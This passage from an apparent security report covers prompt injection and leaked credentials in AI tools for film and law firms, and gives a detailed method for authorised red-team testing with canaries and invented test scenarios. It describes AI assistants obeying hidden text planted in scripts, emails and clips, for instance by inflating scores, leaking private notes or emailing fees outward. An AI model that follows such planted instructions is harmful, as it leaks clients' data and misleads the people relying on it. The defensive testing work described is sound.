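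Suppose a planted note makes the assistant deepen the blacks in every night scene of *The Ferry Office*. With a CDL offset of −0.03, a slope of 1 and a power of 1, every value below 0.03 becomes zero. A man the director placed in the shadows behind the clerk could vanish. The scene would still look good, and a reviewer who hadn't been at the shoot might think the darkness was intended. Lightening the shadows instead could make a real phone number readable on a wall that the production had darkened to hide it.

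A single picture can't show whether such a change was intended, but the project's settings can. If the colourist asked the assistant to match 40 of an episode's 700 shots, the settings of the other 660 should stay the same. A program can check this without anyone judging how the shots look, provided that somebody saved a snapshot of the settings first. The server's log, if it keeps one, would also show any commands that the colourist's request doesn't explain.

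The 40 requested shots are harder to check because their settings were supposed to change. As with a doctored court filing, a tester can repeat the request on copies of the project with and without the suspicious text. The results can be compared using the standard measure of colour difference, ΔE = √((ΔL)² + (Δa)² + (Δb)²), where L is lightness and a and b are the colour's positions on green–red and blue–yellow scales. People start to notice a ΔE of about 2. A model's grades vary from run to run, so the text is a likely cause only if the difference between the copies is clearly larger than the differences among the clean runs.

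LUTs need a separate check, because a small alteration can escape a visual test. In a table with 33 points per channel, changing one point inside the grid affects only the eight cells around it, or 1 in 4,096 of the possible colours. That could shift the red of a sponsor's logo but leave faces unchanged, and a test shot without that red would not show the alteration. Comparing the file byte for byte with the version the cinematographer approved would reveal the change.

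Resolve 21.1 also lets users save settings as presets, so a colourist who likes a manipulated result could unknowingly apply the same settings to other episodes. If the camera originals and an earlier version of the grade survive, the grade can be corrected with only a loss of time. A broadcaster with only the finished file cannot recover the man in the shadows, because every value below the cutoff is now the same black.

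## Exposed API keys and access tokens

A stolen API key or access token can be used at any time, whereas a prompt injection planted in a project note can spoil a colour grade only while the colourist's AI assistant is reading the project. Prompt filters don't stop the thief, because the thief never sends the tool anything.

### What a stolen credential buys

A stolen model key gives the thief at least free use of the model, which can cost the owner a great deal. *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI*, by the security company CloudSEK, collects bills that developers described on public forums. A three-person team in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month owed $82,314 after 48 hours. A solo developer received a budget alert at $40 and cancelled his keys within ten minutes, but still got a bill for $15,400 because Google's billing figures ran about 30 hours behind.

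The loss is roughly L = r(d + s), where r is the thief's spending per hour, d is the delay before the owner finds out, and s is the time it takes to shut the key off. In the Mexican case r was about $1,700, so a 30-hour reporting delay would cost about $51,000 before the owner could react. People with small bills have little reason to post about them, so these cases are probably worse than the typical theft.

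Some providers store documents that customers upload for the model to reuse, and the key that calls the model can also list them. CloudSEK tested a key from ELSA Speak, an app for practising English pronunciation, and got back a list of stored audio files that were probably users' speech samples. The other 31 keys it tested led to empty stores. If a contract-review tool uploaded every draft to such a store, anyone with its key could list the drafts.

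An access token for a connected service can give an attacker far more access, depending on its scope. For *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the landing pages of about 10 million websites for credentials and checked which ones still worked. The 119 working tokens for GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, could be used to read and change 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token gave access to 3,496 repositories and some gave access to none, although the tokens' appearance doesn't show the difference.

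### Where credentials leak

| Where the credential sits | Who can read it | How it usually gets out |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's server | The supplier's staff and software | A break-in, or a reply that includes the credential |
| The code of a web page | Every visitor | The page delivers it to the browser |
| A mobile app | Anyone who downloads the app | Someone unpacks the app's files |
| Settings of a plug-in or MCP server | The user and other programs on the computer | Malware copies it, or the user publishes the settings |
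| Logs | Support staff, the model, the model's provider | A program prints a request with the key still in it |
| Shared workflows, scripts and datasets | Everyone who receives the file | The user forgets that the key is inside |

*Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) explains how keys end up in web pages, where any visitor can read them, even though most developers know not to type them into the code. A developer keeps the key in a separate settings file, but the program that packs the code for the browser copies it into the published page. The key is then exposed even though it doesn't appear in the source code. Keys can also reach the page through settings it fetches after loading, or through a script from an outside company. Sometimes a scanner flags a key, but staff suppress the alert because the page would stop working without the key.

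In one application that Gorijala tested, the developers had encrypted the settings but left the decryption key three lines away in the same file. The same construction appeared in 16 applications with unrelated code, so he suspects a shared template. Demir and colleagues found that 62% of the exposures in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, were in files produced by packing tools.

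Mobile apps have the same weakness, since anyone can download an Android app and unpack it. In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) examined 181 apps that use language models and got around at least one restriction, such as a payment wall or a limit on topics, in 127. Only 11 of the apps exposed their provider's credentials. Many others sent requests through the developer's own server, as security guides recommend, but those servers gave new guests free access without limiting how many guest accounts one person could create. The servers behind two apps still answered requests after the apps had disappeared from Google's store. Moving a key to a server therefore helps only if the server checks who is sending requests.

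Credentials stored on servers give the widest access. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a site where people share models, datasets and small AI applications, disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored for those applications. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that the disclosure does not establish that the intruder took or misused every secret. A server can also expose credentials without a break-in. Gorijala found two addresses that sent passwords for Microsoft's sign-in service to any browser that requested the page's settings.

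An MCP server usually starts from a settings file on the user's computer. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a yearly count by a company that sells software for detecting leaked secrets, analysed such files on GitHub. Google API keys made up 19% of the working secrets in them, and PostgreSQL database log-in strings 14%. GitGuardian noted that popular set-up guides had recommended pasting keys straight into the file, and people copy sample files and change as little as they can. The colourist on *The Ferry Office* could easily do the same, then send the file to a colleague who wants the same assistant.

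Malware can reach even a file that nobody shares, as the Disney theft showed for saved passwords. GitGuardian also analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through shared code, and counted 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 infected machines. About 59% of the machines were automated build computers, so the figures are more relevant to the companies that make artists' tools than to artists' own workstations.

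Logs leak keys when programs print whole requests, including the key, in messages meant to help developers trace faults. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), agent software captures what its add-ons print and puts it in the model's context, so a user can get a printed credential by asking the model for it. An instruction injected into a contract could presumably make the model reveal it too.

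Everything in a model's context is also sent to the model's provider. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos put fake credentials into nearly two million prompts and watched for anyone trying to use them. Prompts had leaked from at least three AI providers. Thieves took a couple of hundred fake keys for Amazon's cloud service, tried some within hours and made tens of thousands of calls. The researchers also found that several resellers on a marketplace for model access could read and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging. If a tool's supplier picks the cheapest available host for each request, the tool may be sending scripts, and any key in the system prompt, to companies the production has never heard of.

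Exposed keys are hardest to monitor in shared files. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, found working credentials in 6,003 public datasets. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information covering, by his estimate, 3.7% of the world's population. Image workflow files probably also contain keys when an artist types one into a field and saves the file, though none of these counts covers workflows separately. Keys also leak through chat. About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded began entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, where people paste keys that colleagues need immediately.

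### The Filevine case

In October 2025 Alex Schapiro, who had been working with Yale Law School on a related project, examined how Filevine protects its data. Filevine, valued at more than a billion dollars, sells an AI platform to law firms. His account, *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025), describes how he obtained a token without using a password, breaking in or entering a prompt.

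Filevine's public site seemed to offer only an account through a law firm or a demonstration on request. Schapiro guessed that an open demonstration copy might exist, so he searched for the company's subdomains, the separate sites it runs under its own web address. One showed a loading screen that never finished. The browser's developer tools, which list the requests a page makes, showed no requests for data, and most visitors would have assumed the site was abandoned.

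The browser had nevertheless downloaded the page's code. In one file, Schapiro found a command that would send a request to a "recommend" function, but the file did not include the address. Another file did, and the address belonged to a server in Amazon's cloud. He read more of the code to learn the request's format, then sent one with a made-up project name.

The server required no log-in. It returned the same list of suggested folders in Box, an online file store, whatever project name he sent. He could not open any files through the function, but the reply also contained a token, which he identified from Box's documentation as a working administrator credential for the law firm's entire file store.

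To confirm this, he searched the store for the word "confidential" and got nearly 100,000 results. He then stopped testing and wrote to Filevine's security team on 27 October. The team thanked him on 4 November and promised a quick fix. He asked about the fix on 20 November, and the team confirmed the next day that it had resolved the problem. He published his account on 3 December.

The account's title refers to more than 100,000 confidential files, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. A search for "confidential" returned a little under that number. Such a search also finds blank templates and email footers, and it would miss a sensitive memo that never uses the word. The count shows that the token worked and that the store was large, which is all a tester needed to establish.

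After talking to Filevine, Schapiro wrote that the site was a non-production instance, meaning a copy outside the live service, and that the incident concerned only one law firm. The exposed token was still serious for that firm, since a test copy with a real client's token gives access to that client's files. Gorijala found the same credentials in the live and test versions of several applications, and notes that test versions usually have weaker access controls and no monitoring.

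The server presumably needed the token to look up folder names, but it only had to send the browser the names. A prompt-injection test would have missed the fault, because Schapiro did not have to influence a model to find it. A tester who used only the product's normal screens would also have missed it, since this screen never loaded.

### Google keys that became Gemini keys

The Box token had too much scope from the start. A key's scope can also grow later without any change to the key.

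Google long used one format of API key for services such as Maps. These keys identified a customer's project for billing, and Google told developers to paste them into their web pages. Google later offered its Gemini models on the same platform. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that when someone switched on Gemini for a project, older keys in that project could start working for Gemini too. Google sent no warning. New keys also worked for every service in the project unless the developer restricted them.

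Suppose the publicity site for *The Ferry Office* includes a harbour map, with a Google Maps API key in the page's code. A year later, a developer enables Gemini in the same project to run the subtitle translator. Anyone who copies the key from the map page can now run up the translator's bill, and perhaps list the dialogue files uploaded for it, even though neither the site's designer nor the developer has broken a rule.

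Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes the secret scanner TruffleHog. The company reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Google replied four days later that the behaviour was intended, but changed its mind after Truffle showed that a key on one of Google's own product sites, public since at least February 2023, could access Gemini. Truffle's findings came out on 26 February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI*.

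Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Gemini refused unrestricted standard keys from 19 June 2026. Google then set September 2026 as the date for refusing all standard keys in favour of a new type, which works only for Gemini by default. These changes stop keys made for Google Maps from being used to access Gemini. They do not protect a key that a developer creates for Gemini and leaves in an app, which Google tells developers in its documentation never to do.

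### How many keys are exposed

The largest count comes from GitGuardian, which found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 belonged to AI services, up 81%. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 still worked.

GitGuardian sells secret-detection tools, so it benefits from reporting large numbers. In its own data, commits grew by 43%, faster than leaked secrets, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. This suggests that developers leaked more secrets because they published more code. AI-service keys are the exception, since leaks of these keys grew nearly twice as fast as commits.

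*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens* cautions that a vendor's total depends on what its detectors cover, how it defines a secret and how it removes duplicates, and that detecting a secret doesn't establish that it worked. According to Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue*, Truffle Security scanned a public collection of code from 224.6 million GitHub repositories and found 543,699 credentials that still worked, about a fiftieth of GitGuardian's total for a single year. The two companies searched different material, but much of the gap probably comes from Truffle counting only working credentials.

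Researchers have also counted working credentials elsewhere:

| Count | Where the researchers looked | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Demir and colleagues | Landing pages of about 10 million websites, September 2025 | 1,748 credentials for 14 services, 181 of them for OpenAI |
| Gorijala | About 2,000 web assets of one organisation | At least one credential in 113 of them |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 181 Android apps that use language models | Provider credentials in 11 apps |
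| Leon | An archive of web pages from November 2025 | 2,863 Google keys that could reach Gemini |
| CloudSEK | The 10,000 most-installed Android apps | 32 Google keys that could reach Gemini, in 22 apps |
| Ayrey | All public datasets on Hugging Face | 221,303 credentials |

Demir and colleagues found working credentials on 9,804 websites, about one in a thousand, while Gorijala found them in 5.65% of one organisation's assets. Demir's team checked only landing pages and tested keys for only 14 services, so its total is a minimum. Gorijala read whole applications, but they all came from one organisation that relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud, and another company's rate could be far lower. A contract-review tool is an application with a lot of code and many connections, so Gorijala's method suits it better, even if his percentage doesn't apply to other companies.

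None of these studies separates tools for film or legal work from other tools. Work by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that attackers need little effort. Their automated tool checked 2,950 Android apps and, for 120 of them, produced a working script that used the app's language model without restrictions.

### Scope and lifetime

The harm from an exposed credential depends on its scope and lifetime. In Gorijala's first case, a web application's code contained a client secret, the password the application uses to log in to Microsoft's sign-in service. An administrator had given the application rights over every user's account, though it needed only the rights of the signed-in user. With the secret and a second key from the same file, Gorijala obtained user profiles and located a function for resetting passwords. He calls the result full account takeover, though he stopped before resetting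 any passwords. With narrower rights, the same leak would have exposed only the application's own resources.

Leaked credentials also stay public for a long time. Demir and colleagues checked older copies of the web for the 1,748 credentials in their study and found that they had been public for 12 months on average. The longest exposure was 60 months, which was as far back as they searched. All of these keys were still online when the researchers looked, so their total exposure will be longer. But a snapshot is more likely to include keys that stay public for a long time, so the typical leaked key may disappear sooner than the average suggests.

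GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found in January 2026 that 64% still worked, as did 77% of secrets from 2025. About a quarter of leaked secrets therefore stop working fairly soon, and owners cancel very few after that. According to GitGuardian, teams avoid replacing keys because they often don't know what else depends on them and fear breaking a running system.

People also confuse removing a key with cancelling it. When Demir's team wrote to the owners of affected websites, the number of exposures halved within two weeks, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%. Anyone who had copied a removed key, or found it in an archived version of the page, could keep using it until it was cancelled. Of the 1,175 keys that worked at the start, 660 still worked about six months later. Over the same months, the number of exposures rose again, from 706 to 1,019, probably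 because developers had accidentally put keys back.

Giving a credential a short lifetime limits the damage when a thief copies it once. This would have helped less at Filevine if the server put a fresh token in every reply, because anyone could have requested another when the old one expired. Replacing the token would have had the same weakness until Filevine changed the server.

Film productions have an additional problem with key lifetime because the organisation is temporary. A post-production assistant on *The Ferry Office* might open the subtitle service's account, create a key with no expiry date and leave when the series is delivered. Emails warning of unusual spending would then go to an address that nobody reads.

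## How an active test is carried out

An active test of a generative AI tool, which security guidance often calls red teaming, needs the agreement of whoever is responsible for the tool. On a production, that person may have left when the series was delivered.

### Permission

Computer-misuse laws in many countries make unauthorised access a crime even when the person means well, so the tester needs written permission before starting. Matthew Elliott told a Connecticut judge that he was auditing the court's AI systems, but the judge still sanctioned him. The company behind *The Ferry Office* can authorise tests of its own accounts and files, but an attack on the script-analysis supplier's servers also needs the supplier's consent. If the supplier rents its model from another company, that company's terms may also restrict simulated attacks.

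Astra's *How to Use the OWASP AI Testing Guide to Pentest AI Applications* (2026), a guide from a company that sells penetration tests, recommends deciding in advance whether to test the live service. Testing the live tool shows how it behaves for customers, but a planted script could end up among the real scripts sent to an executive. A separate test copy avoids this risk, but it should match the live tool. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a detailed guide to simulated attacks, recommends using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as in production.

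Astra also recommends asking whether the model learns from what users submit. If it does, a planted document could change the answers that other customers receive later, so the supplier should switch learning off for the test accounts.

The permission letter should name the accounts, dates and types of attack, cap the spending, and give a phone number for someone who can shut the tool down at any hour. It should also state what the tester should do if they come across real confidential data, which happens even in careful tests.

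### Test accounts and dummy material

AppSec Labs, a security company, recommends testing for leaks with two accounts that hold different data. The tester logs in to one and tries to get the other's data. AppSec Labs also warns that only someone who knows the real data can tell a real leak from a plausible invention. If the tester asks the law firm's assistant for another client's fee and it answers £60,000, the model may have made that up. If the tester earlier wrote a dummy contract with a fee of £41,730 and the assistant gives that figure, the leak is real.

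The test should use dummy material in place of unreleased footage and privileged files (confidential communications between lawyers and clients), because the supplier may keep copies in logs that the tester can't delete. The risk is greater if the supplier trains the model on what it receives. In *SAFE-AI* (2025), Kressel, Perrella and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, point out that a model which stays unchanged after reading sensitive information can't leak it later as a result. If the information does change the model, the model might leak it, and the owner then has to treat the model itself as sensitive.

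The dummy files need to resemble the real ones. A two-page script is a poor substitute for a 110-page one because a planted sentence makes up a much larger share of the shorter text. For the colour-grading assistant, a few minutes of footage shot in the office will do, as long as the clips have the same kinds of names, notes and file properties as the real ones.

### An inventory of inputs, credentials and outputs

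The tester then lists every input that outsiders can supply to the tool, every credential the tool holds, and every person or program that acts on its output. The table of five tools at the start of this report is a rough version of this list, but a test needs more detail. For the client-communication assistant, for example, the inputs include the body of an email, its attachments, the sender's display name and calendar invitations.

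Kressel and colleagues divide an AI system into its environment (such as networks and storage), its software platform, its model and its data, and expect every risk to be addressed in at least one of them. This division helps a tester notice gaps, such as testing the model but not the shared folder it reads from. They also warn that assessors used to conventional software may miss faults in systems whose behaviour varies from run to run.

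Each permission on the list needs a reason. In *3 Vulnerabilities in Generative AI Systems and How Penetration Testing Can Help*, Rey (2025) demonstrates a model that was supposed to help users query particular datasets but had access to many more. Clever requests made it return other customers' transactions. Rey's team therefore documents each function and its intended access before trying to push the model beyond them. The law firm's assistant could have the same fault if its token opens every client's mailbox folder.

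### Choosing the tests

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, revised in August 2026, explains the main risks and suggests remedies. Test procedures are in the separate AI Testing Guide, which OWASP (2025) released in November 2025. OWASP's file list for the guide contains 32 tests: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for the infrastructure and 5 for the data.

Five of the application tests cover most of what could go wrong on *The Ferry Office*: indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, leaks of users' own inputs, unsafe outputs, and agents that exceed their limits. The test for leaked inputs is easy to overlook. The tester submits sensitive data and looks for it in later sessions, other users' answers and logs, according to *owasp-ai-testing*, mastepanoski's summary of the guide.

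Respan, a company that sells testing software, suggests in *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) matching each of the ten risks to the feature of the tool that makes it possible. If a risk has no matching feature, either it is irrelevant or the inventory of features is incomplete. Respan also recommends recording which edition of the list was used, because the numbering changes between editions. In 2025, LLM06 was excessive agency, which means that a tool has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. In 2026, excessive agency rose to third place and LLM06 became unbounded consumption, which covers runaway use and cost.

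The published guidance agrees that testers should examine the whole application instead of only its model, and test the documents it reads as well as what its users type. When OWASP (2026) announced the new list, its founder, Steve Wilson, advised security teams to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to enforce limits on what it can access and do.

Guides agree less on what a test should cover. OWASP's AI Testing Guide includes bias, toxic output and invented facts, because its stated aim is overall trustworthiness, while OWASP AI Exchange concentrates on attacks. A supplier could therefore truthfully claim to have followed the AI Testing Guide after testing for invented facts but not planted documents, so a buyer should ask which tests it ran.

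Pass criteria also differ. The AI Security Verification Standard, another OWASP document, has 191 requirements that an assessor can check one by one, such as whether an agent's credentials change on a schedule. The second of its three levels is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and seems right for tools that handle unreleased scripts and contracts. Pass-or-fail checks like these suit credentials, but a model's resistance to injection varies from run to run, and OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting it as a rate.

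The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, official guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has testers set thresholds before they run the tests. Under OWASP AI Exchange, testers first remove attacks whose effects the owner would accept, but they judge the severity of successful attacks after the test. Setting thresholds first is safer for a production, because once the tool is in use, a team facing a delivery date can easily persuade itself that a 3% leak is tolerable.

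### Planted documents and canaries

OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending planted text by the route an attacker would use. For the script-analysis tool, this means uploading a file instead of pasting a sentence into a chat window. For the law firm's assistant, it means sending an email from an outside address. The text then passes through the same extraction program, filters and search as real material.

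Before planting any instruction, the tester should confirm that hidden text reaches the model. The script-analysis tool lists props, so the tester can add a line in white type that mentions a green ceramic pelican. If the pelican appears in the props list, the model received the hidden text. If it doesn't, a later attack may fail only because the extraction program dropped the line.

The pelican is a canary, a harmless marker that exists nowhere else. Different tools need different kinds:

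| Canary | Where the tester plants it | What its appearance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invented prop | Hidden text in a script | Hidden text reaches the model |
| Random code and an odd sum of money | Dummy file of one client | The file leaked, if either turns up in a reply to another client |
| Invented place name | One line of dialogue | The translator read that line, if the name turns up in its output |
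| Web address used only once | A planted email | A program loaded the address, at the time in the server's log |

A canary code of twelve random letters and digits has 36¹², or about 4.7 billion billion, possible values, so it won't appear by coincidence. But a model that summarises a file may leave the code out and still reveal what the file says. Pairing the code with a memorable invented fact catches some of these leaks but not all, so a missing canary never proves that nothing leaked.

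Web addresses can also give false alarms, because some mail filters open every link to check it. The tester can send the same email with a different web address to a mailbox that has no AI assistant, and disregard any requests that both addresses receive.

The tester needs to choose a check for each planted document in advance. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a support ticket with a hidden request for a database password. The check is whether the system calls the function that retrieves passwords and then sends data out. Watching the function calls is more reliable than reading the answer, because an agent can forward a file and then write an ordinary reply.

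The same guide recommends including harmless inputs as controls. The harbourmaster's line ordering the gate to be opened should appear in the Korean subtitles, and an ordinary contract full of commands should pass through the review tool without triggering an alarm. A busy firm will soon stop using a filter that blocks half its real contracts.

OWASP AI Exchange notes that a model's resistance to an attack in a single message does not predict how it behaves over a longer session, so the tester should also try an exchange of ten emails, each going slightly further than the last. Varying the wording, format or language helps to find gaps in a filter. OWASP AI Exchange gives such variations limited weight in estimating risk because they mainly measure how much effort an attacker needs, and easily available tools can supply that effort. Automated tools can produce and send the variants, but the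 tester still has to fit them to the documents that the product handles.

### Credential checks and where to stop

The tester looks for credentials everywhere the tool's users can see, such as page code, settings files and logs, and checks whether each credential's scope and expiry date suit its purpose.

The limits on a credential also need testing without the model. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending requests straight to the software that controls access. Suppose the law firm's assistant should only be able to read email. If a request made with its token sends a message, the restriction existed only in the system prompt, where an injection can get around it. Document search also fails the test if a search run with one client's rights returns another client's passages, even if the model later declines to quote them.

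If a tester finds a key, one harmless call is enough to show that it works, preferably one that returns only the account's name or permissions. The tester then stops and tells the owner. In the Filevine case, Schapiro stopped after one search of a law firm's files. Opening files, generating text at the owner's expense or trying the key on other services goes beyond what is needed to show that the key works. If a service has no harmless call, the owner should run the check. The report should show only the last few characters of the key, because including the full key would leak it again.

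Testers should also avoid affecting real people or real files. An attack on the client assistant must not send email to the actual lead actor, and a deletion test should use only files created for the test. If another company's data appears, the tester notes what happened without copying the data and reports it immediately.

Cleaning up can also serve as a test. OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking that deleted documents also disappear from the tool's search index and temporary stores. The tester deletes the dummy client file and, a day later, asks the assistant for the invented sum it contained. If the assistant still gives the figure, the contents of real files probably also remain after deletion.

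### Output checks

Every way that data can leave the tool needs a separate check. AppSec Labs lists two faults that a tester who uses only the normal screen would miss: a filter that covers prose but not structured output, and an API that returns data that the screen hides. For example, the script-analysis tool might hide a reader's private comment on its summary page but include it in the file it exports to the scheduling software.

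For tools that show answers in a browser, Rey's team tests whether harmless markup in an answer runs as code, whether the tool accepts invisible characters, and whether the page can load pictures from outside servers. A web-address canary helps with the last check.

Some outputs need a person's judgement. For example, a Korean reader may have to decide whether a planted note softened a threat in the subtitles. That reader should see the versions in random order without knowing which had the note, because people who look for manipulation tend to find it.

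The test can also include reviewers. OWASP AI Exchange suggests checking whether urgent wording or fatigue gets a bad action past someone who would normally stop it. With a partner's permission, the law firm could put one altered draft among a morning's forty replies and block that draft from being sent. If a lawyer misses it, that suggests the firm gives reviewers too many drafts, and the report shouldn't name the lawyer.

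### Why one try proves little

A tester who tries an attack with success rate p in n independent attempts has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing it work at least once, the same formula that applies to an attacker's repeated attempts. For a 95% chance, the tester needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up.

| True success rate | Chance of seeing it in 10 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
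|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

The same arithmetic applies when every try fails. An attack that succeeds 4.9% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row (1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049). For n tries, the corresponding rate is roughly 3/n. If a supplier reports that all 60 tries failed, the attack probably works less than one time in twenty, which may not be enough assurance for a firm that receives 500 emails a day.

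Tries are independent when the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. A tool may break this independence by storing its first answer about a file and returning it every time, so that 60 tries count as one. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may become more or less likely to resist later attacks. The supplier may change the model halfway through, or notice the attacks and block the account, after which every try fails for a reason that would not affect a new attacker. Testers can reduce these problems by starting a fresh session each time, changing a harmless detail in the file and mixing normal requests among the attacks.

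A tester can also miss a fault by repeating a single wording. Suppose one wording in twenty always works on a certain tool and the others never do, so the average success rate is 5%. A tester who tries one wording 59 times has only a 5% chance of finding the fault, while a tester who tries 59 different wordings once each has a 95% chance.

Most tests use several wordings and try each one several times. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tries as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of tries, m is the number of tries per wording, and ρ measures how alike the results for one wording are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With six wordings, ten tries each and a ρ of 0.5, the 60 tries are equivalent to about 11 independent ones. If none succeeds, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is about 24%, compared with 5% for 60 independent tries.

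Even independent tries measure only the attacks the tester thought of. Someone who buys the same tool and spends a month on it may find a wording that works far more often.

### A worked test of the script-analysis tool

The script, results and company practices in this example are invented. The makers of *The Ferry Office* want to know whether a writer can raise a script's score with hidden text, and whether the tool can reveal readers' private notes. The company sends the tool's summary to the writer's agent with each rejection, so anything in the summary may reach people outside the company.

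The tester writes a full-length dummy script and makes three copies, each containing the hidden line about the ceramic pelican. The first copy is the control. The second also has a hidden sentence asking AI readers for a high score, and the third has one asking them to include any readers' comments. The tester then puts a dummy reader's note in the test account's script folder. The note contains a random code and a made-up limit of £41,730 on what the company would pay.

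The tester sets the rules before starting. A score of 8 or more counts as a successful attack, because the executive reads every script that scores that high. For the notes, an attack succeeds if the summary contains the code or the sum. The tester runs each of the three copies 30 times in fresh sessions, rotating the order so that a change of model partway through would affect all three equally. The pelican appears in the props lists from all three copies, so the hidden text is reaching the model.

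| Score | Runs of the control copy | Runs with the hidden request for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6.0 | 12 | 9 |
| 6.5 | 9 | 7 |
| 7.0 | 3 | 3 |
| 9.0 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 6.15 | 6.73 |

The instruction made no visible difference in 24 of the 30 runs, which averaged 6.17, but in the other six the score jumped to 9. This raised the overall average by about 0.6. A tester who reported only the averages would have called the effect small, although one submission in five would have gone straight to the executive.

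Chance could explain the six high scores, but the hidden sentence is a much better explanation. If the tool was going to produce six high scores in these 60 runs whatever the script contained, the probability that all six would fall in the doctored set is C(30,6) / C(60,6), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is 593,775 / 50,063,860, or about 1.2%.

The rate is less certain. Six successes in 30 tries give an estimate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%. The estimate also applies only to this wording and this model. If the true rate is 20%, a tester who tried once would have had an 80% chance of finding nothing.

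In the test of private notes, markers appear in two of the 30 summaries from the third copy and in none from the control. The same calculation gives a 25% chance that both would fall in the doctored set even if the hidden request had no effect, so the comparison does not show that the request caused the leak. The tool may occasionally mention readers' notes without any prompting. The markers existed only in the dummy note, so their appearance is enough to show that the tool leaked it. One summary contains the code and the other has only the £41,730, so a search for the code alone would have missed the second.

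More runs could show what caused the leak, but the company needn't wait for them. A tool that summarises scripts for outsiders doesn't need access to readers' notes, and removing that access would stop the leak whatever the cause.

### Evidence, severity and the report

For every run, the tester records the time, the account, the exact file, the full answer, the tool's settings and, if the supplier discloses it, the model version. Microsoft's security guidance for AI systems, *Artificial Intelligence Security*, recommends logging attack success rates and the system's responses in one place, with an audit trail of methods, findings and fixes. These records need protection because they show how to attack the tool. The permission letter should state who may read them and when the tester will delete them.

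Severity depends on how often the attack works, who can attempt it and what happens when it succeeds. These invented findings show how the three combine:

| Finding | Successes | Who could do it | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant emails a dummy fee to an outside address | 1 of 60 | Anyone with the firm's address | Confidential data gone for good | Critical |
| Contract tool leaves out a planted indemnity clause | 3 of 30 | The other side in a negotiation | The client may sign a bad clause | High |
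| Summary reveals a reader's private note | 2 of 30 | Possibly any writer who submits a script | A spending limit reaches the writer's agent | High |
| Script score rises to 9 | 6 of 30 | Any writer who submits a script | An executive wastes an evening | Medium |
| Planted marker darkens a shot | 12 of 30 | Companies under contract | The colourist restores a saved grade | Low |

The most serious attack here is the one that succeeds least often, while the most frequent is the least serious. Multiplying the success rate by the harm would hide this because it ignores how many times the attacker can try. If the emailed instruction has a true success rate of 1 in 60, a stranger who sends 200 emails has about a 97% chance of at least one success, assuming independence. The other side in a negotiation may have only a few drafts in which to try an attack. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing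 high-impact outcomes just because they seldom appear in tests.

The guide also advises testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks, so the likelihood is high wherever outsiders can write to the tool directly. For planted documents, the likelihood depends on whether someone can insert the text unnoticed. For agents, the guide adds four factors: how much the system does without approval, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. An injected note that the assistant saves to its memory therefore deserves a higher rating than one that spoils a single reply.

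OWASP AI Exchange allows the owner to accept a successful attack if it triggers an alert and the response is quick enough. That is reasonable for a darkened shot, which the colourist can restore the same afternoon. It seldom works for a leaked fee, because the email has already arrived by the time anyone reads the alert.

The report should describe each finding so that another tester can repeat it, and give the number of successes and attempts instead of just a pass or fail. Astra recommends stating the consequence. An executive can act on "a stranger's email made the assistant send out an actor's fee" more easily than on "indirect prompt injection possible".

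OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings, and Respan recommends labelling anything the test didn't reach as untested. If nobody sent the law firm's assistant a calendar invitation with hidden text, the report on *The Ferry Office* should list that route as untested, alongside the routes that withstood testing.

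## What automated scanners detect and what they miss

Security companies often warn that automated scanners miss faults specific to AI tools. Many of these companies also sell active tests, so the warning needs checking.

A scanner can find a fault only if the fault leaves a trace in the material it reads and somebody has written a rule that separates the trace from normal content. Five kinds of scanner matter for tools like those on *The Ferry Office*:

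| Scanner | What it reads | Rule it applies | What it finds well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application scanner | Replies from a running site | Known warning signs, such as a database error after an odd request | Missing log-ins, old server software, simple injection into databases |
| Static code analysis | A program's source code | Dangerous patterns, and paths from outside text to a sensitive command | Outside text that runs as code |
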